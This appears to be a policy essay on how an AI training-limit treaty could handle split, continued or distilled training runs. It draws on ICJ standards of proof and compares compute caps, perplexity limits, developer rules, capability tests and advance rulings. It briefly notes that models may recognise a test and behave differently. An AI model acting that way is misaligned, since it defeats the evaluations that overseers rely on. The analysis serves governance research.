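Tomka describes the usual standard of proof at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) as close to a preponderance of the evidence, which means the winning side's evidence only has to outweigh the other's (*Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, 2022). The Court requires stronger proof for grave accusations. In the genocide case that Bosnia brought against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for claims of "exceptional gravity" (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007). It required "a high level of certainty" for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide.

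The International Court of Justice confirmed this approach on 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). According to *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the Court had condemned a state for genocide. EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) considers "fully conclusive" proof practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. It also notes that the judges treated one UN body's reports with some caution because its investigators had only needed "reasonable grounds to believe" their findings. A tribunal would also ask what standard of proof inspectors had used under a training treaty, so inspectors should state how sure they were of their findings.

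Judges would probably want near-certainty before finding that a government secretly organised a prohibited run. Exceeding a training limit isn't comparable to genocide, but the charge is serious, particularly if it could lead to an attack. A charge that the government failed to notice a company's linked runs is less serious and should need less proof. For either charge, a strong parameter match could show that one model descends from another, but a distillation test with a 2% error rate would need support from records.

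A tribunal may be unable to get direct proof if the accused state controls the data centre and the files. The International Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty in the *Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 45 people died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. The Court found this unproved, but it concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for giving no warning.

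The judges inferred from circumstances that Albania knew about the minelaying. Albania had been watching its coast closely, and experts reported that its lookouts would have seen the minelayers, who needed at least two hours. Albania later protested about the British ships that cleared the mines but not about the minelaying. Because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible, the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", especially where linked facts lead to a single conclusion. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Krylov doubted that indirect evidence could ever be enough to hold a state responsible.

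Suppose model B's parameters match those of model A, which only one state laboratory held. Suppose also that B's training began in the same data centre a day after A's ended, and that the government refuses to hand over the checkpoints. A tribunal could reasonably infer that the laboratory continued A's training and that the government knew. If A's parameters were public, the match would be much weaker evidence, because anyone could have downloaded them.

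Inferring a plan is harder. In the Bosnian case, the Court would accept a pattern of conduct as proof of intent only if the pattern could point to nothing else. A developer that continued a model because the first results were good might leave the same pattern of runs as one that had planned every stage. Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports alternative explanations. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) reports that the judges in the Myanmar case agreed on the test but divided by nine votes to six, because the minority thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain the attacks.

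The MIRI draft allows force on credible evidence of a breach, so a government could attack a data centre over a match between two models or runs that the International Court of Justice would consider far too weak to prove a violation.

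## Would another kind of limit avoid the question?

A tribunal needs proof that two runs belong together only because the treaty limits the size of a run. Negotiators could limit something else, such as a developer's total research or the quality of the finished model.

There is a reason besides splitting to consider another kind of limit. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes post-training, although a reply there notes that "most" may leave out the largest models. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model below 10^26, even with its training stages added together.

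### A cap on all research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move computation away from research that makes models more capable. For every job on its chips, a company would log who started it, the chips, time and data it used, and any other jobs it launched. The company would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish each category's share of chip-hours, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computation to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

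Under such a cap, a developer gains nothing by splitting a run, because a run split into five jobs uses as many chip-hours as it would as one. Further training counts when it happens, however old the model is. If a company distils its own model, the log includes both the generation of the answers and the student's training. The log includes the teacher's training only once, in the period when the company did it, so the same computation isn't counted again for each of twenty students. But a company that distils a rival's model through a public service has no record of the rival's computation.

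The cap would also cover the small experiments that a limit on runs leaves out, which matter because they produce better training methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements to pre-training and concluded that limits on computation alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically. A cap on total computation would at least make developers choose between experiments, though those that need the least computation would continue.

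However, a cap on a share of computation doesn't prohibit any particular model. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and is allowed to use 15% of them for capabilities research. It could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's main limit, in about two days, and one of 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. In a post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, and MIRI's agreement is one of their two suggestions.

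A treaty could instead cap each developer's training compute, say at 10^24 FLOP a year. A developer could then put 10^24 FLOP into a model in December and another 10^24 in January, and somebody would still have to decide whether to add the two amounts together.

The larger dispute would be over what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that they have no precise definition. A company might train a model to monitor other models and later find that it writes excellent code. Companies could also do capabilities research on chips outside the log. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) regards unmonitored chips as a way around almost any limit on research inputs. Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even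 if companies tried to mislead the auditors.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit on the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If q is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

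perplexity = exp(average of −log q)

Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of −log q is about 1.39, so the perplexity is 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the loss that developers try to reduce in pre-training.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only once they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI's strongest internal model had reached 0.732 by November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration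 in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Inspectors could test the pre-trained model without knowing how many stages its training took or whose parameters it started from. They could also test checkpoints and stop the training just before the limit. They would give a distilled model the same test, but if it learned mostly from another model's answers, it might be more capable than its score on ordinary text suggests.

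Loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

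Those comparisons come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He warns that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, and that they could even disguise ordinary next-token prediction as part of that stage, as 机器之心 reports. Negotiators would then have to decide where pre-training ends, as before.

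They would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,200 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8, though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

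Deliberate distortion is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could give zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this. But a developer might also switch to a different training objective, or add data that happens to worsen the score, and it may be unclear whether this is cheating or ordinary research. The developer loses little by scoring badly, since customers don't pay for low perplexity.

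Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They would like it much better if it also restricted research into training methods. Without that restriction, unused discoveries would pile up, and a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could catch up very quickly. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki doesn't name one.

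### Rules for the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. For example, a regulator might cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It could then require these companies to keep records and admit inspectors for all their work, however they divided their training into runs.

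Regulating selected companies is attractive for a law about safety practices, but a ban must also define what those companies may not do. Unless the treaty stopped them from training models altogether, it would still need some limit on their training.

It would also need to define a developer. As under California's SB 53, several companies could train one model while each stayed below the level. The test for closely related companies in tax treaties would treat them as one developer if they had the same owner, but not if they were independent partners or volunteers, as in the Covenant project. Distillation is the worst case for this approach. The 8-billion-parameter student discussed earlier would cost only about $240,000 to train, so a small firm could make one from a large company's model without coming under the treaty.

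### Limits on what models can do

A limit on tested capabilities comes closest to the treaty's purpose. AI companies already have something similar in their voluntary safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the companies specify dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical knowledge build biological weapons, and test whether a model has them. The test is the same whether the model came from one run or ten, or learned from a teacher model.

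MIRI's objection that the results come too late depends partly on how negotiators write the duty. A developer could accidentally break a treaty that banned the creation of a dangerous model. If the treaty instead required developers to test regularly, and to stop and report when a score passed a set level, a surprising result would be a breach only if the developer carried on. This duty would be fairer, but the dangerous checkpoint would still exist, and someone could steal it.

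The tests are also getting harder to design. Understanding AI notes that nobody has a good way to measure performance on tasks that take weeks or months, so the abilities that tests can measure may increasingly differ from those that matter. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kaplan prefers to combine loss as an early warning, capability scores after post-training, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability scores are harder to distort than perplexity, because a developer can hardly lower them without selling a worse product or lying.

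A capability limit also has a splitting problem, though. Four models might each score below the limit but score above it when they work together, with one planning and the others writing code and running experiments. Inspectors would have to decide which combinations to test and with what tools, and a developer could assemble a new combination after the inspection.

### A ruling before training starts

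Negotiators could also keep the limit on runs but settle doubtful cases in advance. In the United States, a company can ask the tax authority for a ruling on a transaction it plans, as Minute Maid did before it merged with Tenco. The authority must follow the ruling when it taxes that company, as long as the company described the facts accurately and carried out the transaction as described. Other taxpayers can't rely on the ruling.

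The Coalition Technical Body could do the same for training. Suppose a developer plans three stages of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If they count as one pre-training run, their total of 9 × 10^23 is legal under the MIRI draft, but if the later stages are post-training, each is three times the post-training limit. The Technical Body could rule that the stages form one run, provided that any later training of the model counts towards the same total. If the developer then added a fourth stage of 2 × 10^23, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^24, which is over the pre-training limit, and the ruling would not protect the developer.

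This goes further than the draft's existing approvals, which let a run start but don't settle how a tribunal would later count it. The treaty would have to make rulings binding on the tribunal and every party. Such rulings would be valuable in a treaty that permits military strikes, because a government could show a suspicious rival that both sides' experts had already examined the series of runs.

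A ruling wouldn't cover every case. A developer that continues training a model only because the first results were good would need a new ruling. For distillation, the ruling would have to name the permitted teacher model and how much of its output the developer may use. Disputes would shift to whether the developer had disclosed everything and kept to its plan, which inspectors can mostly check from logs and checkpoints.

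Tax law also shows why a government shouldn't issue these rulings to its own companies. In 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Irish tax rulings had given Apple an unlawful advantage of about €13 billion. A joint body would be safer, though slower. It should treat silence as a refusal, whereas one version of MIRI's text lets a run proceed if nobody objects within thirty days.

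The number of applications could also be a problem. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, so a run at the reporting level of 10^22 would cost around $10,000, which many developers could afford. The Technical Body might rule only on series of runs that would total more than half the main limit.

### Replace the run or define it better

| Limit on | Split training | Further training | Distillation | What a developer could divide or disguise instead |
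|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computation | Settled within one company and period | New training counts | Counts only the company's own work | Companies, periods and the labels on jobs |
| Perplexity | Settled | Misses reinforcement learning | Partly settled | Training objectives, data and stages |
| The developer | Settled for its duties | Settled for its duties | Misses small firms | Companies |
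| Tested capabilities | Settled | Settled | Settled | Systems made of several models |

The case for a research cap is strongest if governments want to slow AI development for a while. The cap allows too much to serve as a permanent ban on certain models. Rules for developers would be a good way to get records alongside any limit, and the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help prove which runs belong together.

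Limits on perplexity or capability are better candidates to replace the limit on runs, because they measure the result of training. But both depend on tests that a developer has a reason to fail, and a tribunal would struggle to judge a government on a disputed score. Chips and running times are easier to verify, and inspectors can check them before any dangerous model exists. These advantages favour keeping the computation limit and drafting a better aggregation clause, which would need only a few sentences in Article IV.

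Advance rulings would make that clause more predictable, but they couldn't replace it. The Technical Body would still need criteria for its rulings, and a developer who meant to evade the treaty wouldn't ask for one. The clause could therefore count runs on the same parameters together unless the Technical Body ruled otherwise. That would give honest developers a reason to ask and remove any advantage to others of not asking.

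Better training methods would weaken the limit even if the aggregation clause were perfect. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as MIRI assumes, then 10^24 FLOP will be enough, after about two years, for an ability that used to take 10^25. The Technical Body would have to keep lowering the threshold, and measurements of perplexity and capability would help it decide when to do so.
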